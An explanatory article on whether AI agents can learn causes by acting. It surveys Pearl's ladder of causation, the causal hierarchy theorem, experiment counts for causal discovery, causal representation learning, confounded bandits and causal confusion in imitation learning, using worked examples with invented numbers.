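# Can AI agents learn causes by acting? Interventional experience and the causal critique of machine learning

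## What is the causal critique, and why might acting answer it?

The causal critique of machine learning is the argument that a system cannot learn causes from statistical patterns in observed data alone. Its best-known advocate is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award and developed much of the mathematics researchers now use to reason about cause and effect. The critique is aimed at passive predictors, which are systems trained only on recorded data that they had no part in producing. Examples include image classifiers and language models during the stage of training when they only predict the next word of existing text.

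Many AI systems now do more than that. They run code and look at the result, move robot arms, play games millions of times, and respond to users who reply. People learn a good deal about causes in a similar way, by acting on things and watching what happens, so a machine that acts might escape the critique.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. In *Turing Award Winner*, a recent interview on The Peterman Pod, he explains them with smoking. At the observational level, we watch patients without intervening and ask how long a heavy smoker is likely to live. At the interventional level, we ask what would happen if somebody forced a person to smoke five packs a day, regardless of that person's inclinations. At the counterfactual level, we look at a particular alert eighty-year-old who has smoked five packs a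 day and ask whether he would be as alert had he never smoked. This last question differs from a forecast because we already know how the man turned out, which is evidence about his constitution.

Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information or assumptions from that level or a higher one. A passive predictor receives observational data. If Pearl is right, more of the same data or a bigger network will not help it answer higher-level questions, because those require a different kind of information.

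Pearl has long tied this to the prospects for general AI. Pearl (2018) described seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only associations, and in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) he expected causal reasoning to make human-level machine intelligence possible. He adjusted his position after language models began to answer causal questions, often well. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), which the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes, he granted that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" for systems that learn from text.

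In The Peterman Pod, Pearl now explains that language models never look at the patients. They read what doctors and researchers wrote about the patients, which he calls "assumptions-laden world models", so the text already contains knowledge from the higher levels of the ladder. He therefore keeps the ladder and denies that language models are a counterexample to it. He thinks the proper test is to give a system raw data about smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it can work as an automated scientist without having read the articles. He expects today's language models to fail. Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, also interviewed him in January 2026 about why he thinks such models will not lead to general AI. Pearl thinks a system that combines their statistical ability with an explicit calculus for interventions and counterfactuals would.

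The causal critique includes a mathematical claim about what observational data can determine and a forecast about what language models will be able to do. The forecast could turn out wrong without affecting the mathematical claim.

### Models, graphs and interventions

The mathematics starts from the structural causal model. Such a model consists of observed variables, background variables that it leaves unexplained, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable's value from some of the other observed variables and some of the background variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow to each observed variable from every other observed variable that its function uses. The graph shows which observed variables directly affect which, but not the exact form of the functions.

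An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside. In the model, one replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged, so the usual causes of X no longer determine it. P(Y=1|X=1) is the share of cases with Y=1 among those where X happened to be 1, while P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is the share one would get by setting X to 1 in every case.

These two numbers can differ greatly when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020; published as a book chapter in 2022) gives a medical example with invented numbers. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients develop hypertension. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with hypertension and usually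 withhold it from the others. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But survival would be 25% if everyone got the drug and 40% if no one did. Resistance is the confounder because it leads to survival and, through hypertension, to treatment.

We can also use the same model to calculate counterfactuals. In the model, about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. No trial can measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) points out that randomising treatment does not by itself determine how one person's outcomes under the two treatments are related.

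### Three explanations of one correlation

A smaller example shows more clearly what acting adds. Two switches, X and Y, are each on (1) half the time and off (0) otherwise, and they agree in 80% of cases. At least three models produce exactly this pattern.

- In model A, X causes Y. A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X but gets it wrong 20% of the time.
- In model B, Y causes X. The coin sets Y, and X is the copy with the 20% error.
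- In model C, neither affects the other. A hidden coin sets X exactly, and Y copies the hidden coin with the same 20% error.

All three models generate records in the same proportions: both switches are on in 40% of cases, both are off in 40%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 10%. A passive predictor that sees X=1 should therefore predict Y=1 with probability 0.8, which is correct whichever model is true. A billion more records would make that estimate more precise but would not show which model is true.

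Now somebody takes hold of the switches.

| Model | P(Y=1\|X=1) | P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) | P(X=1\|do(Y=1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: hidden common cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two short experiments can distinguish the three models, which no amount of observation could do. The first sets X to 1 a hundred times. In model A, Y copies X, and the experiment would give around 80 cases of Y=1. In B and C, Y does not depend on X, so it would give around 50, a difference that is hard to mistake. The second experiment sets Y, which separates B from C because X follows Y only in B.

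### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem with the two switches is general. They say that the interventional level collapses to the observational level, for a true model M, if every structural causal model that matches M on all observational probabilities also matches it on all interventional ones. Passive data would then settle every question about the effects of actions. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers all three levels and states that the models for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. The levels "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has probability 0 of having a collapse, although such models exist.

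The "almost" isn't needed for the step from observation to intervention, which is the step that matters to the causal critique. All the exceptions are between interventions and counterfactuals. With two or more observed variables, there is always another model with the same observational probabilities but different effects of actions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) has the same result and describes it as the old rule that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

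The proof constructs a rival model. If the observed variables depend on each other, the rival has a hidden variable that drives all of them, and no observed variable affects any other. Model C is roughly this kind of rival to model A. If the observed variables show no dependence, the rival contains an effect that the records cannot reveal. In one such rival, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. This is possible because the patients whom the treatment would save never receive it in ordinary practice.

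The theorem concerns exact answers, but passive data do narrow the range of possible ones. In the two-switch example, X is already on in half of all cases, and forcing it on changes nothing in those. X and Y are both on in 40% of all cases, and X is on with Y off in 10%. P(Y=1|do(X=1)) must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.9, whatever the hidden arrangement. That range is consistent with X having a strong effect on Y and with X having no effect. The amount of missing information varies in larger systems, but it can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which the information still needed to answer interventional questions grows in proportion to n², even with unlimited observational data.

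Learning about causes from passive data is possible, but only with assumptions. Researchers call a quantity identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely, and much of causal inference consists of working out which assumptions are enough. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows the causal graph from some source other than the data, so she knows that doctors used hypertension, and nothing else that affects survival, to decide whom to treat. Patients with hypertension are 23.75% of the population, and all the treated ones survive. Among the remaining 76.25%, only 1.64% of the treated survive. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which is the survival rate if everybody took the drug. She can calculate this without giving the drug to anyone.

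Weaker assumptions sometimes suffice. If we assume that no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel out, we can often recover parts of the graph from observational records alone, though not in the case of the two switches, where there is no independence to work from. Pearl is comfortable relying on judgement here. In The Peterman Pod he remarks that nobody needs an experiment to say that the rooster's crowing does not affect the sun. A passive predictor, however, has to get such judgements from its designers or from the people whose writing it was trained on.

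### "Agents intervene"

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Its regret is how far its performance falls short of the best possible policy. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised and unsupervised learning at the observational level and reinforcement learning at the interventional level. One can therefore reply to the causal critique that the theorem about passive data does not apply to agents, because they are not passive. *POLICYGRID* (2026), a conference abstract on embodied agents, treats each action as "both decision and experiment". A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* says that people can likewise run a trial on anything that interests them, because their knowledge and their decisions are joined.

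Pearl does not really dispute this. When asked on The Peterman Pod whether robots that run experiments and pool their data could supply some of what is missing, he answered "Sure", and added that he would still want to know how humans do it. In the 2023 interview he placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", because it learns from the interventions it makes but not about actions it has never tried or combined. So the disagreement is over how much an agent gains by acting. On that point, the reply to the critique could mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

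The claim may be about data, namely that acting supplies observations that passive records lack. This is mathematically true, as the two switches illustrate, provided the action really is an intervention. An agent in model C that looks at the hidden coin and sets X to match it will find that Y agrees with X 80% of the time, and will learn no more than the passive predictor. Not every system called reinforcement learning does its own acting, either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes online learning, in which the agent tries out policies itself, from off-policy learning, in which it learns from data generated by another agent's behaviour.

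Someone who says that agents intervene may instead mean that agents learn about causes from the data their actions produce. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems and training methods. Pearl gives a reason for doubt when he observes that a monkey works for bananas without being curious about how they grow. The same can happen to a machine in the switch example. Suppose an agent controls X and gets one point whenever Y is on. Always turning X on is the best policy in model A, and it is as good as any other in B and C. The agent can therefore follow this policy forever, with zero regret in all three models, and never learn which one describes its world.

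The most ambitious reading is that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, because it could not perform so well otherwise. Similarly, in AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), the researcher Matteo Ceriscioli sees a strong link between an agent's ability to adapt its causal understanding and its ability to reason with it. A small change to the game helps show why the claim might be true. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points each time it touches X. In model A, turning X on is still better than leaving it alone, at 0.7 points a round against 0.5. In B and C it is now worse, at 0.4 against 0.5. An agent that keeps its regret near zero in all three worlds has to turn X on in A and leave it alone in B and C, so something inside it must distinguish A from the other two. It still has no reason to tell B from C. That would take a task where setting Y is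 worthwhile. And if the world switched from A to B between training and use (a distribution shift, meaning a change in the process that generates the data), the agent would have to notice that its own actions had stopped working, because records of the untouched switches would look the same as before.

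## What can experiments reveal about causes?

Two short experiments were enough for two switches. A system with more variables has many more possible causal graphs, and an experimenter has to decide which variables to set and how to combine the results. The easiest case to start with is an ideal experimenter, who can measure and set every variable and has unlimited data. We can then remove those advantages.

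### Structures that observation cannot separate

Suppose the records also include a third switch, Z. Y agrees with X in 80% of cases and with Z in 80%, while X and Z agree in 68%. Once we know Y, knowing X doesn't help us predict Z any better. At least three causal structures produce exactly these records. In the chain X → Y → Z, a coin sets X, Y copies X with a 20% error rate, and Z copies Y with the same error rate. In the reverse chain Z → Y → X, the coin sets Z, Y copies Z, and X copies Y, again with 20% error at each step. In the fork X ← Y → Z, the coin sets Y, and X and Z each copy Y with that error rate.

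| Structure | Y on, after setting X to 1 | X on, after setting Y to 1 | Z on, after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Z → Y → X | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| X ← Y → Z | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Setting X distinguishes the first chain from the other two structures, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Eberhardt (2013) points out in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* that setting the middle switch distinguishes all three. So even in a system this small, what an experiment reveals depends on which variable one sets.

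Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independencies among the variables, including those that hold only given the values of other variables. Two assumptions connect graphs to data. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects give us more information about it. Faithfulness, mentioned earlier, is the assumption that no independence comes from effects cancelling out.

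Observation can identify some causal graphs. For example, smoke and steam may be unrelated, but either can trigger an alarm. If the alarm is ringing and there is no steam, smoke becomes more likely. Neither a chain nor a fork produces that pattern, so we can infer from the data that both arrows point into the alarm. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 possible loop-free graphs on three variables into 11 equivalence classes. The six graphs in which every pair of variables is directly linked form one class, and observation can't determine the direction of any arrow in them.

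### How many experiments are enough?

One way to test whether one variable directly affects another is to vary the first while holding everything else constant, and to repeat this for every combination of values. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 295,245 experiments in the worst case. They prove that nine experiments are enough if each one randomises a single gene. More generally, N variables (N greater than 2) require at most N−1 such experiments, and in the worst case all N−1 are necessary.

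The experimenter needs fewer experiments because correlations among the variables she leaves alone still show which pairs have a direct link. Suppose that Z affects both X and Y, and Y also affects X. An unlucky experimenter randomises X first. Nothing responds, but Y and Z remain linked. She then randomises Y. X responds and Z does not, and the data show a direct link between X and Z. She already knows that X does not affect Z, so Z must affect X. Y does not affect Z either, so the link between them runs from Z to Y. This also means that Y cannot affect X through Z, so its effect on X must be direct. The two experiments have determined the whole graph. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results would not reduce the number needed in the worst case.

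Randomising several variables at once requires far fewer experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2005, posted online in 2012), by the same three authors, shows that about log₂(N)+1 experiments are then enough for N variables, and that this many are necessary in the worst case. Eight variables take four experiments instead of seven, and a thousand take ten instead of 999.

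For example, with eight variables, the experimenter numbers them in binary from 000 to 111. In the first experiment she independently randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and in the second and third she does the same for the second and third digits. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair some experiment sets one variable and leaves the other free. If the free variable responds, and the response does not run through other variables, there is an arrow from the set variable to the free one. If there is no such direct response, either the two have no link or the arrow points the other way, because randomising a variable cuts the arrows into it. A fourth round, in which she only observes, resolves these cases by showing which pairs are linked. This round is necessary because she sets variable 111 in every experiment and so never sees it vary naturally.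 With seven variables she can leave that number out, and three experiments are enough.

These results depend on a good many assumptions:

- no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones
- there are no feedback loops, and the way cases enter the data does not itself create correlations
- faithfulness holds, and the data show every independence without error, which in effect means unlimited samples
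- the experimenter can set any variable, and setting it changes nothing else except through its effects

The first and last of these are the hardest to grant to an agent in the world.

### Hidden common causes

Randomisation prevents hidden confounders from affecting the variable being randomised. If a coin decides who gets a drug, no hidden trait of the patients can affect who gets it, and any difference in survival is an effect of the drug. But the small numbers of experiments given above are enough only if links can also be inferred from correlations among the untouched variables, and a hidden common cause can make two of those variables correlate when there is no link between them.

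Eberhardt gives an example in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, while one hidden variable affects both X and Z and another affects both Y and Z. Setting X alone doesn't show whether X also affects Z directly, because Z would respond through Y anyway. Setting Y blocks that route, but X and Z still correlate through their hidden common cause. Setting Z removes any direct effect X has on it. Eberhardt constructs two such models, one with the direct effect and one without, that give identical results in every experiment on a single variable. To tell them apart, one has to set X and Y together and see whether Z still depends on X. More generally, he shows that with hidden variables, the worst case requires an experiment that sets all the variables but one.

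An extra assumption, such as linearity, can replace the extra control. If all effects are linear, effects along a path multiply and effects along separate paths add up. For example, if a unit of X raises Y by 0.5 and a unit of Y raises Z by 0.4, the route through Y accounts for an effect of 0.2. If setting X one unit higher raises Z by 0.5, the other 0.3 must be direct. Eberhardt reports that, given linearity, experiments on one variable at a time always suffice, even with feedback loops and hidden confounders. Without such an assumption, loops and hidden confounders are difficult to handle together. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) notes that existing methods for passive data give no general guarantee of finding the graph when both are present, and therefore turns to designed experiments.

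Hidden variables increase the number of experiments needed. For n variables, the straightforward method first finds the arrows with n experiments, each setting every variable except one. It then runs a separate experiment for each pair without an arrow, setting all the other variables, to see whether a hidden cause connects the two, so the total grows with n². *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables* (Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim, 2017) gives a method that reduces the total to a number proportional to d·log²(n) + d²·log(n), where d is the largest number of direct links any variable has.

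Their method first finds which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. For n variables it uses 2·log₂(n) experiments, rounded up, so eight variables take six. For every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment sets the first and leaves the second free. Hidden causes cannot create a false link between the two, because they no longer influence the variable that the experimenter sets. The method then repeats the procedure while also setting large random groups of variables, which blocks indirect routes and shows which effects are direct.

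The last step is to locate the hidden common causes. For two variables with no arrow between them, the experimenter sets the direct causes of both and checks whether they still correlate. This check is useless if X affects Y, because the two will correlate with or without a hidden common cause. Kocaoglu and colleagues instead compare P(Y|X) with P(Y|do(X)), while holding the other direct causes fixed. A hidden common cause makes the two distributions differ, except in special cases.

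*Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables* reduces the number of experiments needed for large, sparse systems. With a thousand variables and at most three links each, checking every unlinked pair separately takes nearly half a million experiments, while the paper's bound for the same step is a few thousand. With eight variables, there are at most 28 pairs to check, far fewer than the bound, so checking them separately is better. A conference reviewer judged the algorithms mostly of theoretical value because they assume that one can set any group of variables and test independence perfectly.

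Some arrows do not show up in any experiment on the measured variables. Suppose a light comes on only when a switch matches a hidden coin. The switch affects the light, but someone who cannot see the coin will find the light on half the time whichever way they set the switch. Eberhardt constructs a less obvious case, in which even setting two variables at a time does not reveal the arrow. Such cases violate faithfulness and need exactly balanced probabilities, so they should be rare. But they mean that experiments rest on assumptions too, and Eberhardt concludes that randomised trials cannot by themselves be a gold standard for finding causes.

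### Soft, clumsy and ambiguous interventions

The interventions discussed so far have all been hard, meaning that they completely replace a variable's usual causes. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) compares these with soft interventions, which alter a variable while its usual causes continue to operate. Assigning people an income at random would be a hard intervention. Giving some of them an extra $10,000 a year is a soft one, because education and family background still affect their income. Sometimes only a soft intervention is possible. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argues that one can make a person believe something but can't make that belief independent of the person's other beliefs. Much of what AI agents do to people, such as sending them a message, is presumably soft in the same way.

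One might expect soft interventions to be worse in every respect, but they are not. Hard interventions destroy information, as the unlucky experimenter found when she randomised X and learned only that nothing responded. Soft ones leave all the arrows in place. If a separate coin decides who gets each bonus, the coin for X will correlate with Y when X affects Y, and will not when Y affects X. The coins do not interfere with each other, so an experimenter can apply all of them at once. Eberhardt and Scheines show that a single experiment is then enough for any number of variables, where hard interventions need log₂(N)+1. (If only one variable can be altered at a time, both kinds need N−1.)

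However, this one experiment needs much more data, because the analysis has to test independencies while conditioning on many other variables. It also loses the protection against hidden confounders. For three variables with a hidden common cause behind each pair, Eberhardt and Scheines found two different graphs that soft interventions on all three cannot tell apart. Soft interventions still work in simpler systems with hidden causes, but Eberhardt and Scheines have no general rule for when.

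Interventions with side effects, called "fat-hand" interventions in the literature, are more dangerous because they can make an experimenter confident in a wrong answer. Take model C of the two switches, where neither affects the other, and suppose that the experimenter's hand tends to brush against Y when she turns X on. Y will then come on more often after she sets X, and she will conclude that X causes Y. Repeating the experiment would only make her more confident in this error. Eberhardt and Scheines exclude such interventions from their theorems.

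A different problem arises when the variable is badly chosen. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who study total cholesterol without knowing that it is the sum of two kinds, one harmful and one protective. In their invented numbers, bringing a person's total to "medium" by raising the protective kind and lowering the harmful kind gives a 10% risk of heart disease, while doing the opposite gives an 80% risk. The rate in the whole population is about 48%, so the same intervention on "total cholesterol" can help or harm. A randomised trial would produce one figure, which would depend on the diet or drug used, and the results would not show that another way of reaching the same total might have the opposite effect.

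### Finding the variables

Spirtes and Scheines's researchers at least had a list of variables, but an agent that sees pixels or reads text has to work out what the variables are. This task is known as causal representation learning. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) divides it into learning high-level features from the raw data and then learning how those features affect each other.

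The first part is impossible without further information. For example, a set of images might show two balls in a box, where the position of the first ball influences the position of the second. The balls' four coordinates determine each image. A network can learn to compress every image into four numbers and rebuild it perfectly, even if those numbers are not the coordinates. The first might be the sum of two coordinates and the second their difference. Any reversible scrambling of the coordinates works equally well for rebuilding images, but one cannot sensibly intervene on a scrambled number, for much the same reason that one cannot sensibly intervene on total cholesterol.

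Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, show how interventions help. They first assume that each image is a polynomial function of the hidden variables (sums and products of them up to some fixed degree) and that different values of these variables always give different images. If a network then rebuilds the images with a polynomial of the same degree, each number it learns must be a linear mix of the true variables plus a constant, such as 2p + 3q + 1, where p and q are two of those variables.

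The learner can then be given a second batch of images, in which an intervention has fixed q at 5 while p still varies, and be required to keep one of its learned numbers constant across the batch. The number 2p + 3q + 1 becomes 2p + 16, which still varies. It stays constant only if the coefficient of p is zero, which leaves q, apart from its units and zero point. The learner does not need to be told which variable the intervention fixed, or at what value. One such intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover all of them, whatever their causal graph.

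The assumptions are strong. There must be at least as many measurements as terms in the polynomial, which means 286 for ten hidden variables and degree three. Images provide enough measurements, but real images are not low-degree polynomials of any hidden variables. For general smooth functions, Ahuja and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, and instead of one intervention per variable, the learner needs many batches, each fixing the same variable at a different value. With imperfect interventions, which may leave some influence of the usual causes in place, the result is weaker because each learned number may still mix a few of the true variables.

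Other theorems exchange one assumption for another. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires et al., 2023) assumes that both the causal relations and the mixing are linear. One intervention per hidden variable is then sufficient, but if even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen et al., 2023) assumes no particular form for the causal model or the mixing function. For two hidden variables, it requires one hard intervention on each, provided there are no finely tuned coincidences. For more than two, its guarantee requires two different hard interventions on each variable.

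The argument of Ahuja and colleagues requires only that one variable stays fixed while the others vary. They note that it also covers images that someone has picked out of passive records because they share a background colour. A passive predictor could therefore find the same variables if somebody sorted its data this way. An agent that fixes a variable itself does not need anyone to sort its data, as long as it can tell which observations belong together. But the theorem does not cover what the recovered variables cause, and to learn that, the agent still needs the kind of experiments described above.

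Methods that learn from video use data closer to what an agent sees. According to the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), CITRIS learns causal variables from image sequences with interventions, including scenes of interacting three-dimensional objects, and its successor iCITRIS also handles effects that occur within a single time step. BISCUIT, which Lippe and colleagues published in 2023, uses an agent's own interactions. Its input includes the video and the agent's actions, but not which objects each action touches. It assumes that each variable behaves one way when the agent interacts with it and another way when the agent doesn't. Under further conditions on the noise, this is enough to identify the variables. Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in simulated robot environments, including a kitchen.

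Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) studied a more limited task, image classification, in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They trained classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits in which the ink colour always matched the size of the number. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time, the same rate at which labels based only on colour disagreed with them.

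To find out what each classifier was responding to, they began with a set of candidate explanations. They repeatedly made an edit on which the remaining candidates disagreed, and discarded those that predicted the wrong result. After an average of 13.6 edits per image, the remaining candidates were guaranteed to agree with the classifier on every permitted edit, provided the original set included the correct explanation. Some classifiers bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and the guarantee could then fail without warning. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69% of these failures. The risk is greater for an agent that has to invent its own variables, because it doesn't start with a list known to contain the right answer.

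### Data, cost and variables nobody can set

Most of these theorems count experiments and assume that each one gives an exact answer, but real experiments give only samples. A hundred trials were plenty for the two switches, where the choice was between 80% and 50%. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes nearly 20,000 trials, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests that fix the values of other variables need even more trials, because each combination of values gets only part of the data, and ten on-off variables have 1,024 combinations. An agent might therefore do better with more experiments that are each simpler to analyse, even though this would be wasteful by the theorems' measure.

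Experiments also differ in cost. *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath, 2017) shows how to find the cheapest set of interventions efficiently when we already know which variables are directly linked but not the directions of the links. The problem is harder when the experimenter has a fixed budget and hidden confounders prevent an exact answer. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) proves that finding the affordable experiments that would most reduce the range of possible answers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Its example with only seven on-off variables allows 16,384 experiments. Inspecting the graph can often rule out more than half of the candidates in advance.

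They also give a small example of what may remain unknown after experiments. They ask what share of people would recover with a treatment but not without it. Based on their invented records, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Running either a trial that treats everyone or one that treats no one would narrow this range to a width of at most 0.5, and running both would narrow it to at most 0.4. As with the counterfactual in the drug example, further trials of the treatment would not determine the exact share.

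Maringgele and Etesami give impossible experiments an infinite cost, which is reasonable because many variables can't be set. Nobody can assign a person's age or change last year's weather. Sometimes this doesn't matter, since one can randomise a drug without setting any of the traits that affect recovery. But the proof that N−1 experiments are necessary relies on a case where it does. If an experimenter leaves two variables unset, and those two are directly linked and both affect all the others, no experiment on the other variables will show which of the two causes the other.

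The drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. Suppose an agent can measure natural resistance and hypertension but can set only the drug. By randomising the drug, it could learn that hypertension influences treatment, and not the reverse. But it could not learn which of resistance and hypertension leads to the other, however many such trials it ran. To work that out, it would have to know something else, for instance that people are born with the resistance and develop the hypertension later.

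## When does an agent's action fail to count as an experiment?

The experimenters in the previous section flipped coins or followed a fixed plan to decide what to set, so nothing in the system influenced their choices. An agent usually acts in response to what it observes, and the same things may also affect the outcome. Its action then has causes inside the system, and do(X=x) may not describe it.

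An action counts as an intervention if no hidden factor, meaning one missing from the data the agent learns from, influences both the action and the outcome. The agent in model C that set X to match the hidden coin could still learn that X does not affect Y if it recorded the coin and occasionally set X the other way. It could then compare Y under different values of X among cases in which the coin fell the same way.

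Most reinforcement-learning agents that explore for themselves meet this condition, because a program computes each action from stored inputs and a random number that affects nothing else. For any given inputs s, P(Y|X=x, s) equals P(Y|do(X=x), s), as long as the agent learns from the same inputs it used to choose the action. This equality may fail for an agent that learns from records of people's decisions, because those people may have acted on information that the records leave out.

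Park and Lee (2026) give the example of a clinic with two treatments in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. Treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of patients. Treatment 1 is somewhat worse and would cure, say, the youngest 30%. Doctors give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. In the clinic's records, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, so an agent that learns from these records without seeing ages will choose treatment 1. If the agent assigned the treatments itself, still without seeing ages, it would find that treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 30%. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls the error the agent makes when it learns from the records confounding bias.

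### The casino

Randomising removes confounding, but it can also throw away useful information. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines whose payout rates depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The same two factors determine which machine the gambler wants to play, though the gambler doesn't realise it. The four combinations of these factors are equally common.

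| Situation | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights steady | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time in the four situations, which averages 15%. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit gamblers and send each one to a random machine. Machine 1 pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30%, and machine 2 also pays 30%, so the casino passes. The inspectors have correctly measured the average effect of playing each machine, but their result gives no reason to prefer either one.

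A gambler can do better by noticing which machine she is about to play and then playing the other. She wins 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% of the time across the rows of the table, or 45% on average. Seeing both hidden factors would not improve her results, because the machine she doesn't favour pays more in every row. She can therefore choose the better machine from her inclination alone, without knowing what the hidden factors are.

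Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a rule, the regret decision criterion. Under this rule, a gambler inclined towards machine x plays the machine a with the highest expected payout among people with that inclination, written E(Y_{X=a}|X=x). When a and x are the same, records of natural play are enough to estimate this payout. When they differ, it is a counterfactual quantity, the average amount that people about to play one machine would have won on the other. An experimenter can still measure it by stopping gamblers just before they play, noting their intended choice and then randomising which machine they use.

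They tested the rule in simulation against Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. After 1,000 plays, ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of about 150, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. Its regret would keep growing at the same rate however long the agent played. Giving the algorithm the gambler's inclination as an extra input reduced the regret to 11. A version that also started with the records of natural play had a regret of about 1.

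The approach requires someone to override the original choice. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. It proposes recording whether patients follow the recommended treatment, which gives partial information about their hidden traits. The issue matters most for AI systems that advise people, since a doctor's first inclination may reflect facts about the patient that the system never receives.

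### Copying the wrong cause

Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, can fail even when the records contain all the information the expert used. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts more than one frame, the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the next frame, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the expert's actions very well, even in recordings it has not seen. But on the road, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so it may never start braking. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

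More information can thus make a copied policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a test in a realistic video game, where Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without information on the car's recent path. The policy with this information predicted the expert's actions better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the Atari game Pong by printing the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen.

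Their remedy first trains a single network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it learns a policy for every possible subset. The learner then plays the task with different subsets and uses the total scores to estimate which inputs help. On two simple control tasks, this found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of episodes. A rival method that also learns by interacting needed about 1,500 episodes on one of those tasks. A variant instead asks the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. It worked on the control tasks but was ineffective on the Atari games.

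The method also depends on sensible variables. Performance dropped when de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each number mixed several factors.

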